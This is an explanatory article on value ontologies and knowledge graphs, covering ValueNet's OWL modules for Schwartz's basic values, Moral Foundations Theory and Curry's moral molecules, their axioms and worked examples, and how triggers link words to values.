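# Knowledge graphs and ontologies of human values for machine reasoning

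## What are value ontologies and value knowledge graphs?

A value ontology is a formal vocabulary that sets out a theory of human values, such as loyalty, security or freedom, so that a computer program can query it and reason with it. It defines the values as classes, names the relations among them, and adds rules for how these classes and relations constrain one another. A value knowledge graph stores facts that link the same values to words, things and situations. Computer scientists have built both, mostly on theories from psychology, to detect values in text and to give software some explicit representation of what people care about.

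"Value" has its ethical sense here. *Ethics in the Flesh* (De Giorgis, 2023) treats a value as a belief or principle that a society or culture considers important or desirable. Values are similar to social norms but more abstract. A norm usually concerns a specific kind of action, such as queueing, while a value such as fairness can lie behind many norms.

### A protest against dictatorship

ValueNet is a network of ontologies of values. *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) demonstrates it with the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship."

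The simplest resource for analyzing this sentence is a lexicon, a list that pairs words with moral categories. It might put "protest" under subversion (the violation of authority) and "dictatorship" under oppression (the violation of liberty). A program using this lexicon would count one match for each category. It would get the same result for "The dictatorship is organizing against a protest", because the lexicon doesn't record how the words in a sentence relate.

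A knowledge graph keeps those relations. De Giorgis and colleagues first run the sentence through FRED, a program that converts English text into a graph. The organizing, the protest and the dictatorship become nodes with labelled links between them. Their program then looks up every node and link in a second graph, which connects triggers (word senses, things or types of situation) to the values they evoke. Here it finds two triggers, both of them synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning in the lexical database WordNet. The noun sense of "protest" triggers Subversion, and the noun sense of "dictatorship" triggers Oppression. The program adds both facts to the graph of the sentence.

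The ontology records that Subversion is the violation opposed to Authority and Oppression the one opposed to Liberty, and that every such pair has exactly one value and one violation. It contains nothing about this sentence or any other. A program that combines the graph with the ontology can infer that the sentence bears on authority and liberty, although neither word appears in it.

The result is still odd, because the lookup returns two violations where a human reader would take the speakers to be defending liberty. To work out the speakers' own position, a program would have to use the word "against", which the lookup ignores. The graph at least keeps the information needed for this, which the word list discards at the start.

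De Giorgis acknowledges a continuing debate over how to distinguish ontologies from knowledge graphs, and stipulates that an ontology is the data model for a domain, while a knowledge graph is data in graph form whose schema relies on one or more ontologies. By these definitions, a formal version of a psychological theory is an ontology, and a long list of triggers is a knowledge graph.

### Triples, classes, axioms and queries

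The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. "Dictatorship triggers Oppression" and "Oppression is opposed to Liberty" are both triples. Triples that share a term are linked, so a program can follow the links from Dictatorship to Liberty in two steps.

A class is a category with members. Security is a class of values, and societal security is a subclass of it, so whatever belongs to societal security also belongs to security. An axiom is a statement that holds for whole classes or relations. One example is "Opposition is symmetric". With this axiom, if Oppression is opposed to Liberty, then Liberty is opposed to Oppression, so nobody has to enter the second fact by hand.

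Most value ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard that gives each axiom a fixed logical meaning. For example, ValueNet uses the OWL terms "some" and "only" to describe a situation of self-transcendence (putting the welfare of others above one's own interests). "Some" requires the situation to have at least one social focus, and "only" rules out any other kind of focus. A situation with no focus at all would satisfy "only", so "some" is needed too.

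A reasoner is a program that derives what the axioms imply and finds contradictions. For example, if someone records a donation to flood relief as a case of self-transcendence, the reasoner infers that the donation has a social focus. If someone else records a personal focus for the same donation, the reasoner reports a contradiction only if the ontology declares that no focus can be both personal and social. Without that declaration, it infers that this focus is both. Much of the work of writing an ontology is adding such declarations, which a human reader would take for granted.

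Reasoning in OWL also follows the open-world assumption, which treats a fact missing from the data as unknown rather than false. If no triple connects "picnic" to a value, an ordinary database application would normally conclude that picnics evoke none. An OWL reasoner would not draw that conclusion, because picnics might evoke benevolence without anyone having recorded it. A value detector that reports no values in a text therefore relies on a convention its designers added, since the conclusion doesn't follow from the ontology alone. OWL also allows different names to refer to the same thing. If someone enters both "harm" and "cruelty" as the single violation paired with care, the reasoner infers that they are the same thing instead of reporting an error, unless an axiom declares them different.

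A query is a request for all the triples that fit a pattern with a gap in it. In SPARQL, the standard query language for this kind of data, a query for everything that "dictatorship" triggers returns Oppression. Builders of an ontology write down, in ordinary language, the questions they want it to answer, and later use these competency questions as tests. De Giorgis and colleagues list several for ValueNet, including what motivation opposes a given value and whether a given sentence contains some value. The axioms alone can answer the first, but the second also requires triggers and a program that reads text, which leaves much more room for error.

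### Schwartz's circle

A value ontology needs a theory of values to formalize. ValueNet includes several, and its developers identify two as the main ones in the literature. The first comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements that every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group. In 2012, he and others divided the ten into nineteen.

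| Value in the original theory | Its goal | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
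| Security | Safety and stability for self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

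Face, the wish to protect one's public image, sits on the border between power and security.

Schwartz's arrangement of the values matters more than the list itself. He places them on a circle by how well a person can pursue them together. Seeking personal success tends to strengthen one's social position, so achievement is next to power. It also tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation is opposite tradition. The circle can be summarised along two axes. Self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

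Under this arrangement, if voting for the left correlates most positively with universalism and least with security, its correlation with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle from universalism. Schwartz gives a real example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition, as he expected, and positively with universalism and hedonism. He reports support for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. There is also some evidence that the list is complete. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought might be missing, and the analyses found no eleventh value.

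In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) expanded the theory to nineteen values because broad values can hide contrasting findings. They describe a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. Concern for the security of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all. A single "security" score would have hidden this difference. They then tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries, and the data supported the distinctions between the values and, for the most part, their predicted order. These were convenience samples, with almost two thirds of the participants at university, so the results are better evidence of how values are structured than of how common each one is.

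Two features of Schwartz's theory are awkward to express in OWL. Schwartz has held since 1992 that the circle is a continuum, like the colour wheel, and that the divisions between values are arbitrary. An ontology needs classes, so it has to divide the continuum, and a reasoner will treat those divisions as real. Opposition between values is also a matter of degree. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances round the circle may be unequal, so values that face each other in the diagram are not necessarily the ones in sharpest conflict. A plain triple stating that one value opposes another cannot record how strongly they conflict.

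### Moral Foundations Theory

The second theory starts from quick moral reactions. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares morality to taste. Cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please tongues with the same few receptors. Similarly, according to the theory, evolution prepared the human mind to react to a small number of recurring social problems, and each culture builds its own morality on those foundations. Each foundation pairs a virtue with its violation.

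| Foundation | Problem that ancestors faced | What sets it off now | Related virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Kindness |
| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
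| Authority / subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Obedience, deference |
| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people consider deviant | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

Graham and colleagues also use the word "triggers" for the things in the world that set off a moral reaction. In a knowledge graph, a trigger is an entry that a person or procedure has recorded as evoking a value, and this record is at best a guess about the reaction.

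The theory is explicitly meant to describe what people moralise about, not to judge whether they are right to do so. When a program uses the ontology to label a text with Sanctity, the label therefore doesn't imply that the text is morally sound.

The number of foundations has never been fixed. Graham and colleagues proposed the five with the best evidence, expected the list to change, and mentioned liberty/oppression as a suggested sixth. In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality, and liberty is still a candidate. ValueNet includes liberty/oppression as a full member, and *That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) describes the theory as having six foundations. With only the original five pairs, "dictatorship" in the protest sentence could not have triggered Oppression, and the only label left would have been Subversion, which refers to the protesters.

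"Opposite" also means different things in the two theories. In one, harm is the opposite of care because it violates care, and nobody holds it up as an ideal. In the other, stimulation and tradition are opposites because they are hard to pursue together, though people can reasonably want either. De Giorgis and colleagues note this difference and give the two theories separate relations in ValueNet. Using one relation for both would imply that seeking stimulation violates tradition in the way that harm violates care.

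### Frames, and what it takes to understand "victim"

Neither theory explains how a sentence can express a value without naming it. To account for this, ValueNet draws on frame semantics, developed by the linguist Charles Fillmore. *Frame Semantics* (Fillmore, 1982) defines a frame as any system of concepts in which understanding one concept requires understanding the whole system, and mentioning one brings the others to mind.

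"Victim", for example, makes sense only within a situation of harm, in which someone or something does an injury and someone or something suffers it. FrameNet, a database of English frames, has an entry for that situation, which PreMOn's *Cause_harm* publishes as linked data. The frame's roles include an Agent or a Cause that injures a Victim, and the injured part of the body may stand in for the person. One example in PreMOn's *Victim* describes a footballer who broke a rival player's jaw. The rival fills the Victim role even though the example contains neither "victim" nor "harm", so a word list that relied on "victim" would miss the case.

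Petruck explains in *Frame semantics* that part of frame analysis is finding out why a community of speakers created a category and including that reason in the account of what the word means. For example, a description of "dictatorship" that left out the people a dictator rules would miss most of the word's meaning.

De Giorgis proposes treating values themselves as frames, so that a value is present in a situation when the right participants fill the right roles. Schwartz's theory illustrates why roles matter. Schwartz and colleagues place universalism–concern next to benevolence–dependability because both involve commitment to the welfare of others, but benevolence is directed at members of one's own group and universalism at everyone in society. Giving away food could express either value, depending on who fills the role of beneficiary.

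FrameNet has a frame for judging someone's morality, but De Giorgis considers it highly incomplete and simplistic, and cites this as one reason for the work on values.

### Why formalise values at all?

People discuss values well without OWL, so the case for formalising them rests on what it might make possible. The builders of these resources have offered several reasons, which are best read as hopes that tests could show to be wrong.

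One use of a value ontology is to provide a shared vocabulary. Psychologists, linguists and programmers use overlapping words for values but mean different things by them, and data labelled under one theory are hard to compare with data labelled under another. De Giorgis and Gangemi also point out that people talk about many values that the major theories leave out, such as fitness, punctuality and wealth. They collected more than 300 of these "folk values" from lists on the web and linked them, where they could, to the values of the two theories. A common format lets researchers state such links, but it doesn't ensure that the links are correct or that other people will adopt the vocabulary.

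Another is the hope for explanations that a person can trace. De Giorgis connects this to the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, and argues that a documented chain of reasoning helps with transparency and accountability. In the protest sentence, a reader can trace the label Oppression back to a particular word sense and trigger. Anyone who thinks that "protest" should not count as subversion knows which entry to dispute, although being able to trace a label does not make it correct.

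The most ambitious hope is to infer facts beyond those stated. De Giorgis and colleagues illustrate this with two visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, a soldier who died blowing up a tunnel to stop an enemy advance. One visitor admires his patriotism, and the other thinks self-preservation should have come first. Using ValueNet, the reasoner derives facts about these values that neither visitor mentioned. ValueNet classes patriotism under both societal security and benevolence, so the reasoner derives that the first visitor's value has a social focus and that its opposites are self-enhancement and openness to change. ValueNet classes self-preservation under self-direction of action, so the reasoner derives a personal focus and an attitude of growth, free from anxiety.

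The derivations follow from the axioms, but they also depend on how someone classified the two words, and the second choice is debatable. A reader of Schwartz might well expect self-preservation to fall under personal security, which Schwartz defines as safety in one's immediate surroundings. If it were classified there, the reasoner would just as validly assign the second visitor the opposite attitude, one of protecting oneself and avoiding anxiety.

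## How is a theory of values turned into classes and rules?

ValueNet's builders had to decide, among other things, where to put self-preservation, what kind of thing a value is, and how to represent a conflict between two values. These choices determine what a reasoner can later derive, including some conclusions the builders probably didn't intend.

### One module for each theory

ValueNet consists of separate ontologies, called modules, that a user can load together or one at a time. ValueCore contains the general notion of a value. Other modules cover Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory, the folk values and researcher Oliver Scott Curry's theory of "moral molecules". Large graphs of triggers connect values to words and things. The modules build on Framester, a hub that links FrameNet, WordNet and similar language resources to databases of facts. The modules take their most general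 categories, such as "description" and "social object", from an ontology called DOLCE.

De Giorgis explains the design partly by criticising an earlier attempt, the Ethics Ontology, which Michael De Bellis developed in 2018. Its class of moral values has Evil, Fair, Utility and Truth among its subclasses. De Giorgis objects that the ontology doesn't record which theory these come from, that utility looks more like a role within a value than a value, and that "Fair" could mean fairness itself or a person who acts fairly. Because Evil is listed there, a reasoner derives that every case of evil is a case of moral value, although a human reader can guess what De Bellis meant.

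Keeping each theory in a separate module solves the problem of tracking which theory a value comes from. Moral Foundations Theory and Curry's theory both include a value called fairness, and ValueNet has a class for each, with a prefix to tell them apart. Software can't infer anything about one class from the other unless someone links them. The modules are also easy to reuse, and the *VAE Ontology*, a vocabulary for software agents that reason about values, builds on them. The problem with Evil, a bad thing classed as a value, is harder to avoid. De Giorgis enters Harm as a member of the class MFT_Value, a subclass of Value, so a query for all values returns harm alongside care.

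### Values as descriptions

ValueCore takes its structure from a design pattern called description and situation. A description is a way of interpreting events that defines the roles participants can play. A situation is a piece of the world interpreted in that way, and it satisfies the description if its participants fill the roles.

One event can fit several descriptions. If a man kills an intruder, the event fits "homicide", with the man as killer, and may also fit "self-defence", with the same man as the person under attack. Two people can agree on what physically happened and still disagree about which descriptions fit.

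In ValueCore every value is a description of this kind. Value is a subclass of ConceptualFrame, ConceptualFrame of Description, and Description of DOLCE's SocialObject, so a reasoner derives that loyalty is a social object. The situations that satisfy values fall into three classes:

- **Recognition:** an agent takes a value to be present in some context.
- **Commitment:** an agent is committed to a value.
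- **Appraisal:** an agent judges a situation by a value.

A historian can recognise honour in a duel without valuing honour herself. She can also judge the duel by the value of care, which the duellists may not have considered. A program with only one relation between people and values could not represent these differences.

Each class of situation has necessary, optional and external roles. In De Giorgis and colleagues' example of feeling ashamed, the person who feels the shame is necessary, its intensity is optional, and its duration is external to the frame.

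Treating values as descriptions has the awkward result that the same value can be both an individual and a class. In De Giorgis's account of ValueCore, Harm is an individual, a single member of a class of values, but in the worked example of Pietro Micca it is a class, with the soldier's sacrifice as a member. OWL 2, the current version of the language, allows the same name for both, but a reasoner then treats the individual and the class as unrelated, so what an author records about harm as a value doesn't automatically apply to particular harms.

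### Attitudes, focuses and quadrants

*Analysis of the third-order structuring of Shalom Schwartz's theory* (Corrons Giménez and Garay Tamajón, 2019) examines a layered version of Schwartz's circle of values, and ValueNet takes its layers from that version.

| Layer | Number of classes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 2 | Growth, free from anxiety; self-protection, avoiding anxiety |
| Focus | 2 | Personal; social |
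| Quadrant | 4 | Openness to change; self-enhancement; conservation; self-transcendence |
| Second-order values | 12 | Broad values, such as security |
| First-order values | 19 | Narrow values, such as societal security |

The number twelve fits the findings of *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, in which the nineteen values group under the older, broader ones. Two values added in 2012, face and humility, join the original ten at that level, and these twelve group under higher-order values. The data came from 3,261 people in nine countries. Both figures match the respondents who answered the 2012 questionnaire on its six-point scale, and the countries are the same, so the study is not independent evidence for the theory. In 2019, Corrons Giménez and Garay Tamajón still knew of only one such test of the full hierarchy.

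Most of the logic is in the quadrants. This is the axiom for conservation, in which a comma means "and":

```
Class: Conservation
  SubClassOf:
    attitude some SelfProtectionAndAnxietyAvoidance,
    attitude only SelfProtectionAndAnxietyAvoidance,
    (focus some PersonalFocus) or (focus some SocialFocus)
```

Under this axiom, every situation of conservation has a self-protective attitude and no other kind. It also has a focus, which may be personal, social or both. The axiom allows all three options because the conservation quadrant includes both personal security, which concerns oneself, and societal security, which concerns everyone.

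The axiom for openness to change is stricter:

```
Class: OpennessToChange
  SubClassOf:
    attitude some GrowthAndAnxietyFree,
    attitude only GrowthAndAnxietyFree,
    focus some PersonalFocus,
    focus only PersonalFocus
```

Every situation of openness to change has growth as its only attitude and a personal focus as its only focus. The axiom for self-transcendence is the same, except that the focus is social. Self-enhancement requires a personal focus but allows either attitude. Schwartz and colleagues give a reason for this. They place achievement on the border between the two attitudes because people may seek success to gain admiration and power, or to confirm what they are capable of.

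Attitude and focus together allow four combinations, and the quadrants overlap in two of them:

| | Personal focus | Social focus |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | Openness to change; self-enhancement | Self-transcendence |
| **Self-protection** | Self-enhancement; conservation | Conservation |

This overlap matters because SubClassOf works in one direction. If someone records a church wedding as a case of conservation, a reasoner can derive its attitude, but it can't derive the quadrant from an attitude and a focus alone. The classification has to come from a person or another system.

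Replacing SubClassOf with EquivalentTo, which turns an axiom into a full definition, would not help, because every situation that meets the conditions for openness to change also meets the looser conditions for self-enhancement. A reasoner would conclude that openness is a kind of self-enhancement, and would classify learning the cello for its own sake as promoting one's own interests. To define the quadrants properly, the builders would need some feature besides attitude and focus.

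### How the quadrants oppose each other

For opposition, De Giorgis and colleagues do use EquivalentTo. They link each quadrant to the one diagonally across the circle through a relation named opposingValueMotivation. For conservation, the definition looks like this:

```
Class: Conservation
  EquivalentTo:
    (opposingValueMotivation some OpennessToChange) and
    (opposingValueMotivation only OpennessToChange)
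```

A situation belongs to conservation exactly when it has at least one opposing motivation and all its opposing motivations are cases of openness to change. Openness to change is defined in the same way in terms of conservation, as are self-enhancement and self-transcendence in terms of each other.

The open-world assumption prevents a reasoner from classifying a situation by its opponents in practice, though this is possible in principle. However many opponents someone records, others may be missing, so the reasoner can't conclude that all of them are cases of openness. It can only use a situation's classification to infer that its opponents are cases of openness.

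OWL restrictions also relate individual members of classes, while the theory is about kinds of motivation. Read literally, the definition implies that for every family that keeps up a tradition, there is a specific case of openness to change that opposes it. A reasoner doesn't require a name or any other details for that case. This is harmless as long as users ask only about classes, but the implied case is not a finding about the family.

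### Pietro Micca and patriotism

De Giorgis and colleagues test the module on the two gallery visitors who disagree about Pietro Micca's death in the tunnel. ValueCore classifies Micca's act as a commitment, each visitor's interpretation of it as a recognition, and each visitor's approval or disapproval as an appraisal. Because recognition and appraisal are separate classes, the module can represent the visitors as agreeing about what moved Micca but disagreeing about whether he was right.

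The first visitor admires his patriotism. The argument that patriotism opposes two quadrants has four steps:

1. A list of words attached to the nineteen values puts "patriotism" under both societal security and benevolence–caring.
2. Societal security is a subclass of Security, and caring is a subclass of Benevolence, so patriotism belongs to both.
3. Security is in the conservation quadrant, and Benevolence is in self-transcendence.
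4. Conservation opposes openness to change, and self-transcendence opposes self-enhancement. Patriotism therefore has opponents in both quadrants.

Step 1 looks up two entries, and the reasoner carries out the steps after it. The societal security entry fits patriotism well, since Schwartz and colleagues measure this value with statements such as wanting one's country to protect itself against all threats. The caring entry fits poorly, because the original theory defines benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, and a nation consists mostly of strangers. Without the caring entry, self-enhancement would not be among patriotism's opponents, and the social focus would no longer follow from the quadrant axioms, because conservation allows both social and personal focus.

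The axioms behind step 4 imply that patriotism opposes only what is a case of both openness to change and self-enhancement, whereas De Giorgis and colleagues presumably meant that it opposes anything in either quadrant. The definition of conservation requires *all* of patriotism's opponents to be cases of openness to change, and the definition of self-transcendence requires *all* of them to be cases of self-enhancement. Pleasure-seeking might qualify as an opponent, since hedonism belongs partly to each. Fighting for promotion in a very traditional firm would not, and if someone entered it as an opponent of patriotism, the reasoner would infer that it was also a case of openness to change.

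The same thing happens with attitudes. Patriotism falls under both conservation, which allows only self-protective attitudes, and self-transcendence, which allows only attitudes of growth. Any attitude it has must therefore be both self-protective and one of growth, which means that it both avoids anxiety and is free from it. De Giorgis and colleagues report that patriotism has both kinds of attitude. This sounds reasonable if it means that a patriot is protective in one way and confident in another, but the rules don't allow the two attitudes to be separate.

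If the ontology declared the two attitudes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both, the reasoner would report a contradiction once patriotism was in both quadrants. The published result is therefore possible only if the attitudes can overlap. The ontology could instead model Micca's patriotism as two situations, protecting the state and caring for its people, each with its own attitude.

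### Where does self-preservation belong?

The word list puts the second visitor's value, self-preservation, under self-direction of action, which belongs to openness to change. Self-preservation therefore has a personal focus and an attitude of growth, and it is opposed to conservation, one of the two quadrants patriotism belongs to.

Schwartz and colleagues define self-direction of action as the freedom to determine what one does. Their questionnaire measures it by asking people how much they resemble someone who wants to make his own decisions about his life, do everything independently and choose freely what he does. For personal security, it describes someone who avoids anything that might endanger his safety, cares a great deal about his personal security and wants to live in secure surroundings. Blowing up a tunnel while standing in it plainly goes against the first of these three statements.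 Schwartz and colleagues dropped that statement from their main analyses to improve their model's fit, but the two they kept also suggest that the act goes against personal security.

Freedom of action is a poor name for what the visitor thinks Micca should have put first, because Micca exercised that freedom when he lit the fuse and gave his life, apparently by his own decision. This is still a problem if someone defends ValueNet's choice by saying that the visitor is standing up for Micca's right to his own life against the demands of his country.

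Moving self-preservation to personal security would reverse its attitude and put both visitors' values under Security, in the same quadrant, so the opposition between their motivations would disappear. The quadrant axioms would also no longer imply a personal focus, so the contrast in focus would depend on a separate axiom for personal security. In this example, a single entry in a word list determines whether the ontology represents the visitors as disagreeing.

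This would accurately represent Schwartz's circle, which places the two kinds of security next to each other. The circle shows which values people can usually pursue together, and safety at home usually goes with safety in the country. In the tunnel the two conflict, because Micca loses his life by saving the state. ValueNet stores opposition between classes of values, so it has no obvious way to represent a conflict that comes from the circumstances.

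### What gets lost from the circle

ValueNet keeps some of the flexibility of Schwartz's continuum, because a query can use the four quadrants, the twelve broad values or the nineteen narrow ones. But it loses the order of the values around the circle. De Giorgis and colleagues list relations for attitude, focus and opposition, but none that links neighbouring values.

On the circle, tolerance of people unlike oneself is next to independence of thought, because both require an open mind. ValueNet places tolerance under self-transcendence, with a social focus, and independence of thought under openness to change, with a personal focus. A reasoner can derive that these focuses are opposed. In these axioms, only the attitude the two values share indicates that they are close.

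ValueNet also leaves out differences of degree. Schwartz and colleagues expect one kind of self-direction, independent thought, to clash more with tradition, and the other, independent action, to clash more with obeying rules. In ValueNet, both kinds inherit the same opposition to the whole of conservation.

Values on the border between two quadrants are harder to classify. Schwartz and colleagues put humility between self-transcendence and conservation because it can come from either. One person is humble out of concern for others and without anxiety, another because society expects it and standing out feels dangerous. Placing humility in both classes would give every humble person both motives, as happened with patriotism, when the theory requires only one. An ontologist could instead split humility into two subclasses, but that would draw another line through the continuum.

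The evidence for where some values belong is also uncertain, and an axiom doesn't show that uncertainty. Hedonism is closer to openness to change than to self-enhancement in about two thirds of samples. Health, which Schwartz originally counted under security, was far from it in 45% of 255 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that its meaning may vary considerably across cultures. Anyone who adds health to the ontology has to choose one position for it that applies to everybody.

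Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues (2023), in *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time*, object to this on principle because they think models like ValueNet assume an "absolutist epistemology", in which knowledge is settled and only needs writing down. Their own graph, built to compare how people perceive values in old texts, uses the relation "is in conflict with" to link two values in a particular time and place. The graph can hold contradictory opinions, but a reasoner can infer very little else from a bare statement that two values conflict.

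The criticism is only partly fair to ValueNet. A recognition in ValueCore has an agent, so the ontology can record that one visitor sees patriotism where another sees waste. But the quadrant axioms apply to all agents alike, and the Schwartz module lists a relation for ranking values across cultures but none for how one person ranks them. The second visitor's complaint was about ranking, since he may well love his country and still think that a life matters more.

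### Pairs of values and violations

The Moral Foundations module has far fewer axioms. Its central class, DyadicOpposition, requires each pair to have exactly one value and one violation. The symmetric relation opposedTo connects the two. Another relation, violates, connects a violation to the norm it breaks.

"Exactly one" includes "at least one", so if someone enters a pair with a value but no violation, the reasoner infers that an unnamed violation exists instead of reporting a gap. "Exactly one" also includes "at most one", which can lead a reasoner to merge harm and cruelty. This limit mattered in practice when the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality. De Giorgis made both subclasses of Fairness, so the pair still has a single value.

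In this version of the gallery example, the first visitor is proud of the liberty that Micca won for Italy, and the second thinks no victory was worth his life. The triggers link the liberty of Italy to Liberty and Micca's sacrifice to Harm. De Giorgis and colleagues then conclude that caring for Micca is a case of Care, because it is opposed to his sacrifice.

Symmetry alone does not support that conclusion. From "caring for Micca is opposed to his sacrifice", the reasoner can use symmetry to infer only that the sacrifice is opposed to caring for him. To classify caring for him as Care, it also needs a rule that whatever is opposed to a case of harm is a case of care. Otherwise, someone has to enter the classification by hand.

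This module also leaves out the conflict between the visitors. Liberty's opposite is Oppression and Care's is Harm, so the module has no relation for a conflict between Liberty and Care. It can represent each visitor's value, but not the fact that honouring one meant giving up the other in this case.

### Moral molecules

In Curry's theory, morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. De Giorgis formalises seven moral elements, each based on a strategy of cooperation and paired with a negative counterpart.

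| Moral element | Strategy behind it | Negative counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Family values | Kinship: special treatment for relatives | Neglect |
| Group loyalty | Mutualism: working together rather than alone | Betrayal |
| Reciprocity | Exchange: returning favours and injuries | Cheating |
| Heroism | Hawk: displaying power in a conflict | Cowardice |
| Deference | Dove: submitting to superiors in a conflict | Disrespect |
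| Fairness | Division: sharing a disputed resource equally | Unfairness |
| Property rights | Possession: respecting whoever had something first | Theft |

The module's axioms are full definitions, so a reasoner can infer that a moral element is fairness if it rests on the strategy of division and has unfairness as its counterpart. But the definitions are circular. The module defines fairness by division and unfairness, division as what generates fairness, and unfairness as what has fairness as its positive counterpart. Once someone supplies one of these labels, the reasoner can fill in the others, but it can't recognise any of them from a scene such as two children cutting a cake.

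A moral molecule is a combination of at least two elements, positive or negative. Fraternity, for instance, combines family values with group loyalty. De Giorgis generated a class for every combination, 16,637 in all. Fourteen elements allow only 16,369 different sets of two or more, so the list must contain some duplicates or extra entries.

De Giorgis points out that these classes can't distinguish fraternity from some family feuds. If two relatives lead rival clans and go to war, drawing everyone else in, their feud involves both family values and group loyalty, so it would get the same label as fraternity. To tell them apart, he writes fraternity as a formula in first-order logic. The formula means that X has a fraternal attitude to Y if X treats a relative in a certain way and treats Y in the same way, although Y is only a member of the same group.

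This is much closer to what the word means, but it uses variables to track who is who, and OWL class axioms don't have them. Under the open-world assumption, someone would also have to state that Y is not a relative. De Giorgis adds that such patterns of interaction are hard to find in ordinary text with existing frames.

### Which inferences go beyond looking up a table?

De Giorgis and colleagues list five competency questions for the Schwartz module. One is whether something is an instance of a value. The other four are about a value's focus, its opposing focus, its attitude and its opposing motivation. A reader could answer those four from a table with nineteen rows. The result for self-preservation, for example, could be read from the row for self-direction of action. The ontology gives the same answers but saves its builders some effort, because they state a fact once for a quadrant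 and every value in it inherits the fact.

Patriotism is different because it belongs to two rows. A table would return both rows and leave the reader to make sense of them. A reasoner combines them, which exposes a flaw in the axioms. If the builders had declared the two attitudes disjoint, the reasoner would have shown them exactly which statements conflict. Finding such mistakes is probably the most useful thing a reasoner does with this module.

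A reasoner can also rule out classifications. If the ontology declares the two focuses disjoint and someone records only that a gift has a personal focus, the reasoner derives that the gift is not a case of self-transcendence.

The quadrant axioms can't infer a value from the participants in a situation. A rule for doing so might be that the focus is personal if the person who acts is also the only one who benefits. Frames have roles for the agent and the beneficiary, so the information could be there, but the axioms require the focus to have been entered already. The formula for fraternity does start from the people involved and how they are related, but De Giorgis offers it as an illustration, and the module's OWL axioms don't include it.

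## How are values linked to words, things and situations?

ValueNet's axioms imply something about a news story or a tweet only when triggers connect its contents to a value. A program needs many triggers because people can express a value such as care through thousands of words, things and situations, far more than anyone could list from memory. Researchers therefore start with a short list of words and use existing knowledge graphs to extend it. Some follow the links from each word to related entries and have a person discard the unsuitable ones. Others calculate how close every concept in a graph is to the starting words.

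### A dictionary with 324 entries

Work that links words to Moral Foundations Theory usually starts with the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009. It lists words for the virtue and the vice of each of the five original foundations, plus 29 entries for morality in general. In *MoralStrength*, Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019) count 158 complete words in the dictionary, such as "abandon", and 166 stems. A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "abuse-" covers "abused", "abuser" and "abuses".

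Stems also produce absurd matches. Kobbe (2023) points out in *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences* that "defen-" is an entry for care, so "defenestration", throwing someone out of a window, counts as a sign of care. "Church-" is an entry for purity, the dictionary's name for sanctity, so any mention of Churchill counts as a reference to purity.

*Knowledge Graphs meet Moral Values* (Hulpus, Kobbe and colleagues, 2020) describes other limits of the dictionary. "Subversion" can mean defying authority, but it means something else to software developers. The dictionary's compilers favoured words whose main meaning is moral, so they left out many ambiguous everyday words and included some very rare ones. They included no phrases and didn't record how strongly each word relates to its moral foundation.

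A word list also omits people and events. Hulpus and colleagues cite Rebecca Reichmann Tavares, a United Nations diplomat who promotes race relations and human rights. Her name is a clue that a text concerns fairness, but a dictionary of moral words would not include it. A graph such as DBpedia, which holds structured information from Wikipedia, has entries for people and can link them to the causes they worked for.

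### Framester

De Giorgis and colleagues looked for a single resource that linked values to word senses, roles, frames and real-world entities, but found none. The components existed in separate databases. ValueNet builds on Framester, a hub that links WordNet, FrameNet, DBpedia, VerbNet (which groups verbs by meaning and grammar) and several other databases. *Semantic Role Labeling for Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text* (2018) puts Framester's size at about 50 million triples.

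The links between WordNet and FrameNet matter most. Version 1.5 of FrameNet covers only about 10,000 words and 1,024 frames, so many English words have no frame. To fill this gap, Gangemi, Alam and colleagues (2016) corrected and enlarged existing mappings by hand in *Framester*, so that a program can go from a WordNet synset to the frames it evokes. They then extended the mappings automatically, on the assumption that if a synset evokes a frame, synsets for more specific terms, similar adjectives and derived words evoke it too. In the sentence "Hagrid rolled up a note for Harry", the hand-checked mappings provide no frame for "note", and only the broadest automatic extension connects it to the frame for texts.

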